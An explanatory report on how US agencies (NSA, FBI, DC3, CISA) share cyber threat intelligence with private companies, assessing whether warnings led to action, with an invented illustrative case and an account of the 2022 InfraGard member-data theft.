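# Standing intelligence liaison between US agencies and private technology firms

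## How does secret intelligence become a warning a company can use?

US intelligence and security agencies learn things about foreign hackers and spies that the targets, many of them private companies, cannot see for themselves. The agencies share some of this knowledge through liaison, a standing relationship with named contacts and agreed rules. Companies use the same channels to report what they find on their own networks. An agency may pass on a single indicator (a technical trace of an attacker, such as a server address or a file fingerprint, that a company can search for or block), or it may call a company to warn that it is the next target. The exchange is mostly voluntary, and the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 gives companies legal protection when they take part. The practical test of any such channel is whether it has produced warnings that companies acted on.

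### Who may do what

The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications and data, so it has the best chance of seeing an attack while the attackers are still preparing it. It is part of the Defense Department (now the Department of War), and its director is also responsible for the security of classified and military networks, according to Horizon's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?* Among companies, the NSA is best placed to work with the defense industrial base, the firms that design, make or maintain military systems. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump directed the NSA and others to form partnerships with "willing" companies to secure advanced AI, in which they may share threat intelligence, among other things. Because the companies must be willing, the NSA can offer such a partnership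 but cannot impose it.

The FBI investigates intrusions and foreign spying inside the United States, and its agents can visit a company to brief its staff. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, is the civilian agency for cyber defence. Under the U.S. Code, its operations centre is a federal civilian interface for exchanging indicators and warnings with outside bodies. CISA does not spy abroad, so it depends on the agencies that do for secret material. It lost about a third of its staff in the year to mid-2026, according to Horizon.

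The Director of National Intelligence (DNI) coordinates the 18 intelligence agencies and sets the rules by which they rewrite secret reports for wider use. Federal Times (2016) reported that when the Obama White House divided up the response to serious cyber incidents, it assigned the FBI to pursue the attacker, Homeland Security to help the victim, and the DNI's office (ODNI) to provide intelligence support through its Cyber Threat Intelligence Integration Center. In August 2025, ODNI's *Fact Sheet* declared that centre redundant, and the office began folding its functions into other units. Michael Daniel, who helped to create the centre, disagreed. He recalled in Federal News Network's *ODNI reforms to disband cyber threat intel unit* (2025) that, before it existed, the White House would ask who was behind an intrusion and often get several answers from different agencies. MeriTalk's *Clayton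 Says ODNI Should Act as ‘Board of Directors’ Over Intel Community* reported that Jay Clayton, then the nominee for DNI, declined in July 2026 to promise the centre's return. A company that hears different things from two agencies therefore has no obvious office to reconcile them.

### From interception to action

The process starts when an agency discovers something such as a server that a hacking group has rented or a list of networks it plans to enter. An analyst writes a report, often without naming the targeted company, because intelligence agencies commonly mask the identities of US persons, a category that includes US corporations. An official elsewhere in government may therefore read about an attack on an American company without learning which one. In *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2023), a study by Congress's audit office, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), transport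 security officials said they had trouble getting such names released and could not tell the companies without them.

The agency that collected the intelligence then has to decide whether a warning is worth the risk. If the target blocks the server, the attackers may guess that someone was watching and move elsewhere, and the agency loses its view of them. Under *Sharing of Cyber Threat Indicators and Defensive Measures by the Federal Government* (2016), the joint procedures that ODNI, DHS, DOD and DOJ issued after the 2015 statute, the originating agency keeps authority over classification, and each agency has its own process for handling requests for release. An FBI agent who holds an NSA report therefore needs the NSA's approval before reading it to the company.

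Before a warning goes to a company, an analyst removes whatever would reveal the source. The result is usually a tearline, a portion of the report that keeps the substance, omits the sources and methods, and carries looser restrictions. ODNI's *Tearline Production and Dissemination*, a 2012 directive, requires agencies to attach one to most reports that contain threat information. If a tearline is missing or too thin, another agency can ask for a better one. The agency that wrote the report generally answers a routine request within seven days. It answers an urgent request, which involves an imminent threat to Americans or their infrastructure, within 24 hours. If it refuses, it must give a reason, and the requester can appeal.

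That is fast on paper, but the time limit only starts when someone asks, and that person must already have seen the secret report and realised that a company needs it. The exclusions are also broad. Agencies may leave out counterintelligence information, material that a foreign government supplied under restrictions, and "sensitive compartmented information", which includes a great deal of signals intelligence. So even where ODNI requires an unclassified tearline, as it does for raw threat information that identifies a specific American target, the text can be faithful to the report and still omit the detail a network engineer would want.

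Even after a text is approved, an agency may be unable to move it off a classified system. Officials at the Commerce, Justice and Defense Departments told inspectors general that they could not use some information from classified sources to protect unclassified systems because agencies had no way to transfer it to them, according to CyberScoop's *Age-old problems to sharing cyber threat info remain, IG report finds*.

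Officials next choose who will receive the warning and through what channel. For a specific target, the ODNI, DHS, DOD and DOJ procedures describe two time limits, both based on the assessed risk. The first is for opening a formal case after the threat information arrives, and the second is for notifying the target after the case opens. Officials can drop the matter at the start if the information is too vague or the risk too small. After opening a case, they can still record a "No Notify" decision if a warning would harm an operation, they lack the resources, or they have no secure way to reach the company. The company would presumably never know about that decision.

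How much detail a company receives depends on the channel. A classified briefing gives the most, but only people with security clearances may attend, though the FBI can arrange temporary clearances for victims. An unclassified notice reaches more people but contains less detail. It can also arrive months after the attacks it describes. One industry council complained to GAO that a March 2022 FBI notice concerned attacks on election officials from the previous October.

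In the last step, the company's staff search their logs for the indicator, block it, and report what they found, which may help the agency spot other victims. This step has many problems too. GAO heard that some infrastructure operators have ten to fifteen employees and hardly anyone who works on security, and CISA officials said that their voluntary reporting system received very few reports. MeriTalk reported that Morgan Adamski, who then ran the NSA's centre for work with industry, called the older pattern "a black hole", in which government pushed out information without context and industry pushed information in, to little effect.

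### An invented example

Tarn Optics, its attackers, and the times and decisions below are invented. The company has 400 employees, two of whom look after security. In both versions, the NSA intercepts the same information at the same moment.

| Time | A call on day 1 | An advisory on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Day 0, 02:10 | The NSA intercepts a server address and a list of three targets, Tarn among them | The same |
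| Day 0, 11:00 | An FBI officer files an urgent request for a tearline and for Tarn's name | Nobody files a request |
| Day 1, 08:00 | The NSA approves a text with the address, the name and the likely way in, an out-of-date remote-access device | |
| Day 1, 10:15 | An FBI agent rings Tarn's head of security | |
| Day 1, 13:00 | Tarn finds no trace in its logs, blocks the address and updates the device | |
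| Day 3, 23:20 | The attackers try the device and fail | The attackers get in and connect to their server |
| Day 4, 09:00 | Tarn reports the attempt, along with a second address that it saw | |
| Day 9, 01:00 | | The attackers copy Tarn's lens designs |
| Day 12, 06:00 | | The attackers switch to a new server |
| Day 30, 14:00 | | A public advisory lists the old address among sixty others and names no target |

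With the call, Tarn has two and a half days to close one device, and it knows which device. With the advisory, blocking the address achieves nothing, since the attackers left that server more than two weeks earlier. What remains is the search, and its value depends on something no agency controls: how long Tarn keeps its logs. If it keeps ninety days' worth, it finds the connection from day 3, works out what it has lost and throws the attackers out. If it keeps fourteen, a search on day 31 reaches back only to day 17. It comes up empty, and Tarn concludes that nobody broke in. (So a late advisory isn't worthless, but it can also give false comfort.)

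How the FBI officer marked the request matters a lot in the first version. If the officer had marked it as routine, the NSA could have answered as late as 11:00 on day 7 and still met the standard. The attackers would have been inside for three and a half days by then, although Tarn could still have saved the designs. The name matters as well. If the bare address had arrived in an automated feed on day 1, a company that blocks such addresses without human review would have cut the attackers off from their server, but a company whose two security people read through lists when they have time might not have reached it by day 3.

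### Forms of liaison, from the loosest to the closest

The loosest form is the published advisory, a public document that describes a threat and the defences against it. Readers don't have to meet any conditions to get it, so the agencies that publish it have to assume that attackers will read it too.

Membership networks, often organized by industry, are a step closer. Companies that join receive notices that do not go to the public, and they can ask questions and compare notes with other members. The content still tends to fit a whole sector rather than one firm, and sometimes it is less specific than that. One industry body complained to GAO that CISA's automated feed of indicators was not tailored to particular sectors.

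In a victim notification, an agency tells an organisation that someone has attacked it or is about to. If the two have no existing relationship, the agent may spend the first hours finding the right person and persuading them that the call is genuine. Of the 21 agencies and outside bodies that GAO interviewed, 20 said strong relationships made information sharing work better.

In a standing two-way partnership, analysts on both sides talk regularly and share what they have seen. Before finishing its own analysis, the agency can ask whether an address means anything to the company, and the company can ask about an oddity it would never file as an incident. This takes time from skilled people, so it doesn't scale easily. The defense industrial base has more than 300,000 companies, and Adamski said the NSA could not communicate with all of them on any given day, according to MeriTalk. Her centre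 instead concentrated part of its effort on the largest cybersecurity companies.

In embedded liaison, the closest form, agency staff work inside a company or company staff work inside an agency. The ODNI, DHS, DOD and DOJ procedures allowed a version of this, in which companies that signed a research agreement with Homeland Security could gain access to its watch floor and have staff considered for clearances. The advantage is that someone who knows the company's network can read the secret report before anyone trims it and point out which details must stay in.

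Close ties to a company make it easier for an agency to deliver a good warning. But if the agency has intercepted nothing about the company, it has no warning to give, no matter how many of its officers work there.

### Five tests of an actionable warning

A warning is actionable if it is specific enough, arrives early enough, and reaches someone able to act, so that the company can use it to find, stop or prevent an intrusion or theft. Five tests based on this definition help in judging real cases.

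1. It is specific. The company can search for or block something in particular, or learns that it is itself a target. "Chinese hackers are interested in your industry" fails.
2. It is early. It arrives before the harm, or while the company can still limit it. The call to Tarn passes easily. The advisory passes only in part, and only if the logs go back far enough.
3. It reaches someone able to act. A chief executive who hears a secret in a classified briefing and may not repeat it to the network team is not such a person.
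4. It is new to the recipient. If the company's own monitoring or its security supplier had already found the server, the agency has confirmed something, which is useful, but it has not warned anyone.
5. A documented action follows. There is a record, from the company, the agency, a court or an auditor, that somebody searched, blocked, repaired or removed something because of the warning.

The fifth test is the hardest to pass, and it is somewhat unfair. Companies rarely disclose that spies targeted them, and agencies rarely disclose how they knew, so some real successes will leave no public trace. A channel that fails this test is therefore unproven but not necessarily useless.

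Agencies more often publish counts of members, meetings and bulletins, which meet none of the five. These counts show how many companies could receive a warning, how many meetings took place and how many bulletins were sent. They do not show what a message contained, when it arrived, whether the reader already knew it or what the reader then did. The Defense Department told GAO that more than 1,000 companies shared information through one of its programmes, but that figure does not show whether those companies caught any intruders. GAO also found that the 2023 federal plan for improving the sharing of threat information had eight initiatives on the subject but no measures of their outcomes. The Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity, accepted that finding but disagreed with the recommendation that it identify such measures.

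## What does the NSA give its industry partners?

The NSA's main office for working with companies is the Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, part of the Cybersecurity Directorate. The agency created the directorate in 2019 to combine its intelligence-gathering and digital defence work, according to Nextgov/FCW's *NSA taps three officials for top cybersecurity positions* (2026). Shortly before the directorate opened, its first head, Anne Neuberger, said she had often heard complaints that some of what the NSA shared, such as internet addresses, was temporary and no longer useful by the time it arrived, according to Inside Cybersecurity's *New NSA cyber director says adding context to threat information is key*. (Tarn Optics had the same problem with its day-30 advisory.) Neuberger wanted to give companies more context in an unclassified setting.

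AFCEA, an association for people who work in military communications and electronics, dates the Center's founding to December 2020. But the Center already had a chief operations officer in November 2019, according to *We're Not Bots*, a profile of her written for the NSA (Fosnaught, 2019).

### How the Center works

David Luber, then the directorate's deputy head, described the Center as an unclassified location where the NSA and defence contractors can talk and share what they know, according to Defense Daily's *NSA Leader Promotes Industry Collaboration on Cyber Issues*. A company can therefore send the engineer who runs its network, even if that person has no security clearance. The NSA still has to clear a warning for release before sharing it.

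The two sides also talk online. In its yearly cybersecurity review, the NSA (2024) reported over 800 "collaboration channels" and around 35,000 "analytical exchanges" with industry. That averages less than one exchange per channel per week, though a few large partners probably account for many of the exchanges.

Every partnership is based on a non-disclosure agreement, as the NSA (2023) told contractors in the previous year's review. A company can therefore describe an intrusion with less fear that its customers or competitors will hear of it. The agreements may also help explain why the NSA's success stories almost never name the company involved, which makes the stories very hard to check.

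The help a partner receives depends a lot on what it can do with a warning. Large contractors tend to have security teams that can search their own networks and report back, and the Center deals with them and their service providers directly. Technology and security companies matter mainly because they reach many customers. If a security firm adds an NSA indicator to its product, its customers benefit without dealing with the agency. Morgan Adamski, the Center's chief until 2024, told MeriTalk that partners such as the security company CrowdStrike also bring expertise on specific adversaries, which the NSA combines with its classified view.

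The NSA claims to have extended its defences to "billions of endpoints" (devices such as laptops and servers) through such partners. That figure refers to how many devices the partners' products can reach. Nobody has published a count of the devices on which an NSA warning stopped an attack.

For small contractors, the Center is mostly a supplier of free security services. Small businesses make up more than 70 percent of the defense industrial base, according to the NSA, and they generally can't defend themselves against a foreign state alone.

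### Four free services

Any company can enrol if it has an active Defense Department contract or subcontract, or access to the department's non-public information. Other companies can't, even if they have something foreign spies may want. To enrol, a company confirms that it is eligible and signs an agreement.

The first service blocks malicious domains. When someone clicks on a link, the computer looks up the numerical address behind the site's name. An enrolled company sends these lookups to a filtering firm that works with the NSA, and the firm refuses to answer if the name is on its blocklist. The NSA supplies the firm with hundreds of new indicators a week, drawn from signals intelligence, its own analysis, and tips from other agencies, companies and foreign partners. Nobody at the enrolled company has to read anything, so the service suits a company with two security staff. Enrolling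 does give the service a record of the sites the company's people look up, and some companies are wary of sharing that with a service backed by an intelligence agency.

The second service scans the company's internet-facing systems for weaknesses. The NSA first makes an inventory of these systems, since small firms often don't know everything they have connected to the internet. It then scans them and returns a list of repairs, with the weaknesses that state hackers are exploiting near the top. In 2023 it added a daily check for publicly known flaws that hackers have started to use. If a company's device in the inventory has one of these flaws, the NSA tells the company which flaw attackers are using.

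The third service, threat intelligence collaboration, comes closest to liaison. The company receives non-public intelligence about threats to defence contractors through a secure, unclassified app that staff can open on a phone. The company can also ask NSA analysts questions.

The fourth is automated penetration testing. Software acts like an attacker inside the company's network, looks for ways to move around, and reports what it finds. The company fixes the problems and runs the test again to check the repairs. The NSA says contractors in a small pilot found more than 25,000 internal vulnerabilities and fixed thousands of the serious ones. The testing is useful, but it doesn't require secret intelligence about who is planning to attack, and a commercial tester could do much the same.

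The automated testing was one of four pilots that the NSA launched in 2023 and planned to run for a year. The others covered cloud security, phishing protection and threat hunting. In threat hunting, the closest collaboration of the four, NSA analysts would search for intruders alongside the company's own staff. By February 2025, the NSA listed automated testing among its standard services, but not the other three.

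The NSA also advertises the services as a way for contractors to meet some requirements of the Pentagon's security certification. In 2026 the Pentagon suspended the outside assessments that were to start on 10 November and began reviewing the whole scheme, as MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Kirsten Davies Tapped as Acting White House Cyber Director* reported. Contractors who wanted the services mainly to pass an assessment now have less reason to sign up quickly.

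### How many partners, and who runs the Center

Published counts of the Center's partners have risen steeply. On the Center's first anniversary, ExecutiveGov's *NSA celebrates first anniversary of cyber collaboration center* reported growth from 10 partners to more than 100, though the NSA has since given the starting figure as one company. One of the Center's experts gave a figure of more than 200 in GovCIO Media & Research's *NSA, Navy See Collaboration, Training as Key to Improving Cybersecurity Posture*, and ExecutiveGov put it above 300 in 2022. The NSA then reported more than 750 in 2023 and more than 1,300 in its review of fiscal 2024. In May 2026, Darren Turner, the NSA's executive director, gave the latest figure of 1,900 private-sector entities, according to The Record's *NSA selects new leads for key cybersecurity posts*.

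Some of these numbers are for partners and others are for enrolments. A partner can be a software maker or a security firm that exchanges information with the Center and has no defence contract. An enrolment is a contractor that has signed up for the free services. In 2023 the NSA had more than 750 partners, some of them government bodies, but provided services to just over 600 companies. In 2024 it had more than 1,300 partners and 1,000 enrolments. The agency has not always distinguished between the two. In May 2024 it described more than 1,000 partners, including major service providers, as having "signed up" for services (NSA, 2024).

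Service enrolment grew by almost 400 percent in 2023, but from a small base. A total of 600 companies after that growth implies roughly 120 the year before.

The 1,900 are only a small share of the companies the Center is meant to protect. The NSA puts the defense industrial base at more than 100,000 companies, and Adamski has spoken of more than 300,000. Even if all 1,900 were defense contractors, the Center would be in direct contact with less than 2 percent of the lower figure. The other companies depend on what the large technology partners pass on.

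The Center has had several leaders as it has grown. The NSA announced Kristina Walter, who had earlier run the Center's work on contractor security, as Adamski's successor. In June 2026 The Record reported, citing unnamed sources, that the agency had chosen Bruce Jones, a career technical and operational leader, as the new head. David Imbordino, the parent directorate's acting director, became its permanent director about a year after the previous one retired.

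The NSA as a whole lost thousands of career staff over the same period, after the Trump administration pressed it to shrink, and Nextgov/FCW reported a significant decline in morale. Neither outlet gave a figure for the Center itself. The loss matters because conversations between analysts require more people than running a blocklist does. If the number of partners rose by almost half from 2024 to 2026 while experienced staff were leaving, the most likely effect is that each partner gets less of an analyst's time. This is a guess, and an updated count of analytical exchanges would help to settle it.

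### Did companies act on the warnings?

The NSA's largest figure is a poor measure of what the agency contributes. By the end of 2023, the domain-blocking service had made 10 billion blocks, but only 20 million of them, or 0.2 percent, came from indicators that the NSA supplied. The rest presumably came from other blocklists. The total is also uncertain, because elsewhere in the same review the NSA describes the 10 billion as domains "processed and/or blocked", and a brochure reproduced there gives 1 billion on one page and 10 billion on the next.

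None of these figures is a count of attacks. Malware on one laptop that tried a blocked domain every five minutes would add more than 8,000 blocks in a month. The NSA is the only source for its claim that the 20 million blocks stopped activity that would otherwise have gone undetected. It could know this only if it knew that no other security product at those companies had the same domains on its list.

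The following year, the Center's programme blocked 3.4 million threats among just over 20 suppliers to US European Command, and 3.2 million of the blocks came directly from NSA indicators. The NSA's share was 94 percent in this small group, up from 0.2 percent across the whole service. Perhaps its indicators had become much better, or perhaps a few infected machines kept trying the same domains. The totals are compatible with both explanations, so they reveal little about whether the service works.

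The vulnerability notices are better evidence than the blocking totals, which pass none of the five tests. In 2023 the NSA sent partners more than 550 notices and had an 80 percent response rate, which it took as proof that companies were fixing problems before anyone broke in. But a response doesn't show that a notice led to a repair, since a company may reply that it has already patched the device or that it will look into the matter next month. The notices still pass two of the tests because they are specific and clearly reach someone.

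The best single case involves the companies that carry cargo and troops for US Transportation Command. The Center extended its support to more than 50 of them and found that several had known software flaws that attackers were trying to exploit. It alerted the companies at once. According to the NSA, they responded within hours, patched the systems and confirmed that nobody had got in. If that account is right, the warning was specific and early, it reached people who could act, and their response is on record. It is less clear whether the warning was new to them, because the flaws were public. But the companies had not patched them and probably didn't know that attackers were trying to exploit them. The NSA is the only source for this account, and it names neither the carriers nor the flaws.

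The NSA describes less of what followed in its other examples from 2024. After tips from several companies, it discovered hackers scanning contractors' systems for a known flaw and notified the contractors before any detectable compromise, but it does not report what they did next. It also helped a partner discover that Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state hacking group, was targeting an American cybersecurity company that supplies software to the military. The published account ends with that discovery. In another case, a security firm shared intelligence about a campaign to trick contractors' employees, and the Center passed it on to the targeted companies. The NSA says this enabled them to "respond and/or identify activity", so it is unclear whether any of them did more than identify activity.

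The Citrix case has some outside support. Chinese hackers were using a previously unknown flaw in Citrix networking equipment to attack several defence contractors. The NSA worked with Citrix and contractors, and exposed the campaign in December 2022, when Citrix released a patch. Within days, the number of vulnerable servers in the United States and allied countries fell by almost 25 percent. The NSA attributes this figure to independent researchers but does not name them.

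The drop is evidence that people acted, but it doesn't show how much was due to the NSA's advisory and how much to Citrix's own patch. About three quarters of the vulnerable servers were still vulnerable several days later. The public warning came late for the contractors the hackers had already attacked. Some of them may have had help sooner, because the NSA says it shared indicators with contractors straight away and worked with industry every day for two months.

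It is harder to say who found the Citrix campaign. The NSA credits its scanning service with helping to uncover it, but in another passage, which appears to describe the same campaign, it says an industry partner detected the hackers. Both accounts could be true. But if a company made the discovery, the Center's contribution was to spread the news quickly to other contractors, and secret intelligence may have had little to do with it.

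The Center has also reported flaws to the companies that make the software. In its first year, it disclosed five critical vulnerabilities in Microsoft Exchange, a widely used email server, so that Microsoft could patch them, according to AFCEA, which cites an NSA article. These are very probably the Exchange flaws that Microsoft patched in April 2021 and credited to the NSA, although that month's update fixed four critical Exchange flaws, not five. They are separate from the better-known Exchange flaws that Chinese hackers were exploiting in early 2021, which Microsoft patched in March. As a warning to Microsoft, the disclosure does well on the fifth test, since the patch publicly shows that the company acted on it. Customers were protected only once they had installed the update.

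### Did secret intelligence make the difference?

The strongest argument for a channel run by the NSA is that it can combine what companies see on their networks with what the agency intercepts abroad. Rob Joyce, who then ran the directorate, said in Defense Daily's *NSA Collaboration With DIB Paying Dividends For Cybersecurity In Other Sectors* that the Center had "married" information from defence contractors with signals intelligence and, in nine months, had carried out some large operations to disrupt hackers.

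The claim is plausible and comes from someone who would know. But the NSA doesn't say what an intercept added in any of the contractor cases above. The scanning discovery began with company tips, word of the trickery campaign came from a security firm, and the carriers' flaws were publicly known. Secrecy could explain the omission. The Center may also often succeed simply because it hears from many companies and can tell each one what the others have seen. A trusted private body could do some of that without intercepting anything.

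One example from 2023 supports the second possibility, because the useful information went from industry to government. The Center identified Chinese hacking activity by analysing unclassified threat data from commercial suppliers, and the NSA then used the results to find the same activity on the government's sensitive networks.

### Neighbouring programmes

The Enduring Security Framework brings together government experts and companies in information technology, communications and defence. The NSA has run its secretariat and has described itself as co-leader with Homeland Security. Members work on persistent problems and publish advisories on them. In 2023, 17 government and 62 industry partners produced six documents, on subjects such as 5G networks and the security of software suppliers. Following the advisories may make a company harder to break into, but the Framework's publications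 don't warn it of specific attempts.

The Defense Department's Cyber Crime Center (DC3) runs an information-sharing programme for contractors that is much closer to the Collaboration Center. It dates from 2008 (Collins, 2026, *War Department's DIB Cybersecurity Program Seeking New Industry Partners*). In May 2026 it had 1,300 member companies and was admitting new ones after a brief pause (Host, 2026, *DC3 Seeks New Contractors for DCISE Voluntary Cyber Information-Sharing Program*). Any contractor that handles sensitive unclassified information can join. Membership is free apart from a few hundred dollars for a certificate to exchange encrypted email. Some companies probably belong to both programmes, so adding 1,300 to the NSA's 1,900 would count them twice.

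DC3 is distinctive because of its view of past attacks. Defence contracts contain a clause on reporting cyber incidents, and DC3 is the single point that receives the reports. When one contractor reports an intrusion, DC3 can remove the company's name and warn the others, even if no agency has intercepted anything. The drawback is that DC3 usually can't give such a warning until a company has been breached.

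In 2025 the programme issued 1,296 threat products and 170,503 indicators, according to DC3 (2025). DC3 calls the indicators "actionable", but it doesn't report how many companies searched for them or what they found. The programme held only 26 meetings and outreach sessions between its analysts and individual partners, about one for every fifty members. Terry Kalka, the programme's director, told Host that 95 percent of its threat data does not appear in commercial sources. That would help with the fourth test, since the information would be new to most members. But the only support for the figure is Kalka's statement, and an indicator can be unique without being useful. Kalka also said the programme had detected and stopped malicious activity on company networks, but he gave no specific case.

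US Cyber Command, the military command that shares its chief with the NSA, exchanges technical information with companies through a programme called Under Advisement. The command's Cyber National Mission Force, which works against foreign hackers, runs the programme. The force could use a company's tip to disrupt the attackers' servers, which might make the company safer even if it never receives a warning. The five tests would not detect this kind of success, because they measure action by the company.

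## What do the FBI's company channels deliver?

Most American companies have no defence contract, so they can't enrol in the NSA's free services. If a security agency contacts them about foreign hackers, it is often the FBI. The Bureau runs membership networks that circulate bulletins and hold events, and its agents separately notify individual victims.

### InfraGard

InfraGard began in the FBI's Cleveland field office in 1996. Its members are individuals, not companies. According to the FBI's *InfraGard Fact Sheet* (2025), it has more than 40,000 members in over 70 local chapters, and they work in 16 "critical infrastructure" sectors such as energy, finance and information technology. The FBI's Office of Private Sector, its headquarters unit for relations with business, manages the programme with a non-profit, the InfraGard National Members Alliance. Each chapter is also a non-profit with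 its own board. Each works with a nearby FBI field office and chooses its own events, so what members get depends a lot on where they live.

An InfraGard applicant must be an adult US citizen who works, or used to work, in one of the 16 critical infrastructure sectors. The FBI checks criminal records and other databases. According to the application form, an outside firm must also verify the applicant's identity, and passing these checks does not amount to a security clearance. The FBI therefore can't use the network to send members classified intelligence.

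The admission rules also affect who receives warnings. Many engineers at American technology companies are foreign nationals, who can't join even if they run a network that attackers are targeting. Retired security managers are eligible, although they no longer have a network to protect.

Members receive advisories, intelligence bulletins and vulnerability assessments from the FBI and other agencies through a private web portal. They can also attend talks and training, and contact other members. In return, they tell the FBI what they see in their industries and report suspicious activity. A brochure from InfraGard (2018) advertised access to iGuardian, an FBI reporting system for hacked organisations.

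### The Domestic Security Alliance Council

The Domestic Security Alliance Council (DSAC) is much smaller and admits whole companies. It links their security chiefs with the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security. According to HSToday's *Domestic Security Alliance Council Marks 20 Year Anniversary*, corporate security chiefs and FBI officials designed it in 2005, modeling it on a State Department council for American companies abroad, and Homeland Security had joined by 2008.

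To join DSAC, a company needs at least $2 billion in annual US revenue, a security team based in the United States, and a direct bearing on national security or economic stability. (An older DSAC description set the revenue threshold at $1 billion.) The company must normally be for-profit, with an exception for health care, and must have worked with an FBI field office for at least six months.

DSAC describes a three-step vetting process. The programme office checks that the company meets the rules, the local field office makes a recommendation, and a membership committee votes. The committee scheduled four voting sessions for 2026, so a company that applies during a crisis will probably not get in before the crisis is over.

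The council has more than 800 member companies. HSToday puts their share of US economic output at nearly two-thirds. That figure probably comes from comparing their revenue with GDP, which would overstate their share because revenue includes the cost of what they buy from other firms. A small company with valuable designs, like the invented Tarn Optics, could not join.

The council gives members tailored intelligence, email alerts, executive training, and access to a private portal and to one another. Members send back information about threats to their businesses. The FBI also gains contacts to call when it needs a company's help with an investigation, according to ISAO's *FBI Domestic Security Alliance Council (DSAC)*.

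### Coordinators, alerts and briefings

A company's everyday contact is the private sector coordinator at its local field office. The coordinator passes on threat reports, arranges meetings, and finds the right agent when a company has a problem such as fraud, hacking or a disloyal employee. DSAC's *Field Office Connectivity* calls this a "one-stop shop". Other companies can also ask for the coordinator, and the council tells prospective applicants to do so.

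The FBI also writes alerts for industry. Its FLASH reports generally contain indicators that a security team can search for, while its Private Industry Notifications describe a threat in broader terms. A FLASH report can therefore be specific, but a company usually can't learn from it that attackers have chosen the company as a target.

Counterintelligence briefings deal more with spies than with malware. Agents tell technology firms and other companies with valuable research how foreign intelligence services approach employees and what might happen to a laptop on a trip abroad. One unnamed DSAC member reported that a briefing on travel to Turkey and China let its executives adjust their procedures. The security chief of the drug company Regeneron said FBI reporting and DSAC briefings had helped his team teach staff about risks to people, information and buildings. These results are useful,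 but neither company describes a warning about a particular spy or theft.

### From a tip to an agent's call

The FBI's other method, victim notification, starts with a particular target. The fullest public account of the process is the Justice Department inspector general's *Audit of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Cyber Victim Notification Process*, released in redacted form in April 2019. At that time, a notification went through six steps.

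1. **Tip.** A victim reported an intrusion, another agency passed on intelligence, or FBI agents found a victim during an investigation. Many victims had no idea that anyone had broken in until the FBI told them.
2. **Grading.** CyWatch, a unit in the FBI's Cyber Division, rated the severity of the incident. If it threatened national security or critical infrastructure, the agencies involved were supposed to hold a conference call to plan the first contact. The goal was to do this within four hours of identifying the incident, or within the first four hours of the next business day.
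3. **Decision.** CyWatch sent the case to a threat manager, a headquarters supervisor responsible for a particular threat. The threat manager read the intelligence and decided whether to notify the victim.
4. **Handover.** If the answer was yes, CyWatch sent a request, known as a lead, to the field office that covered the victim's area.
5. **Contact.** An agent visited, phoned or emailed. Agents preferred to visit unless the office already knew the company.
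6. **Exchange.** The agent shared as much as classification rules allowed. The agent often asked for the company's logs, and for permission to monitor its systems and watch the attackers at work. The company could refuse unless the FBI had a subpoena or other legal order.

The last step serves two purposes that may conflict. A company usually wants the intruders out quickly, but the FBI may learn more if they stay for a while. The FBI's rules deal with a similar conflict when a warning might damage an investigation. EPIC's *FBI Victim Notification Procedures ‘Unreliable’ and ‘Incomplete’* (2019) quotes procedures that the privacy group obtained through a lawsuit, under which notification should occur "even when it may interfere with another investigation". The inspector general, however, reads the rules as requiring agents only to consider notifying the victim in such cases, which leaves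 the threat manager a good deal of discretion.

### What the inspector general found

The auditors interviewed 51 FBI officials, visited six field offices, and spoke to NSA and Homeland Security staff. They also heard from 14 organisations that had received notifications, including companies, universities and public utilities. They examined about 20,000 entries, mostly from November 2014 to December 2017, in Cyber Guardian, the database the FBI used to track notifications.

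Seven of the 14 organisations had received at least one notification that came too late, or with too little detail, for them to respond meaningfully to the attack. One company heard about an intrusion nine months after it happened. The agent's information was thorough, but the company struggled to find logs that went back that far and had to hire an outside firm to deal with the intrusion. In another case, the FBI notified the wrong person.

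Fourteen organisations are too few to show what share of 20,000 notifications arrived late, especially as the auditors chose them. But FBI staff at headquarters and in the field agreed that timeliness was a problem. They mostly blamed classification, since the intelligence they received from other agencies was almost always secret. The inspector general also found that some delays occurred because victims' names were masked in other agencies' reports.

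The auditors couldn't rely on the database to show how long the average warning took. At least 61 entries showed the FBI notifying a victim before anyone had observed the incident. Of 31 field agents the auditors asked, 29 did not use the type of lead that fed notifications into the database, and five had never heard of it. Contractors searched the FBI's case files by hand every day to find notifications the agents had left out. Only 34 percent of the notifications the auditors sampled from one national security case were in the database, partly because the FBI had concentrated on entering criminal cases until the end of 2015. Homeland Security was also failing to record most of its own notifications there.

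These gaps affected victims as well as record-keeping. If one agency can't see that another has already called a victim, it may call again, and agents worried that a second call could scare off a company that had agreed to monitoring. Some victims may also get no call at all. The inspector general concluded that the FBI could not determine whether it was contacting all of them.

Some of the omissions were deliberate. Recording an organisation as a victim could lead another FBI office to send it a letter about its legal rights. One agent told the auditors that he avoided recording a victim because the letter might upset a fragile agreement to monitor the victim's systems. He was protecting a source of intelligence, but this made the FBI's records of its warnings less complete.

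To make a warning useful, agents wanted to give victims the affected internet addresses, the dates of the activity, details to search for in the logs, and an unclassified tearline. The FBI's policy guide did not require any of this, and the quality of a notification depended heavily on who wrote the lead.

The inspector general made 13 recommendations, 12 of them to the FBI. The FBI accepted all 12 and promised guidance on timeliness, minimum contents for a notification, better training, and work with the NSA to speed up requests for unclassified information. The Justice Department objected to the wording of the thirteenth, on updating its victim guidelines, but not to its aim. The FBI was also building a replacement database, CyNERGY, which it planned to introduce in fiscal 2019. The database was designed to show the time between an attack and its entry in the system, and between that entry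 and the notification.

When the audit came out, the inspector general had not closed any of the recommendations because the FBI still had to supply evidence that it had carried them out. GAO's later study, from 2023, covered information sharing in general, but it includes a complaint about a late FBI notice in 2022, which suggests that delays persisted, at least for alerts.

### The theft of InfraGard's member data

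In December 2022 a hacker who used the name USDoD advertised a stolen database of more than 80,000 members of the FBI's InfraGard program on a criminal forum for $50,000. KrebsOnSecurity (2022), a news site run by the journalist Brian Krebs, broke the story and interviewed the seller.

The hacker claimed to have applied in November as the chief executive of a large American financial company, using the executive's real Social Security number, date of birth and mobile number, but an email address that the hacker controlled. Approval arrived by email in early December. The portal required a one-time code at login but let users receive it by email, so the hacker never needed the executive's phone. The executive told Krebs that the FBI had never made contact about an application.

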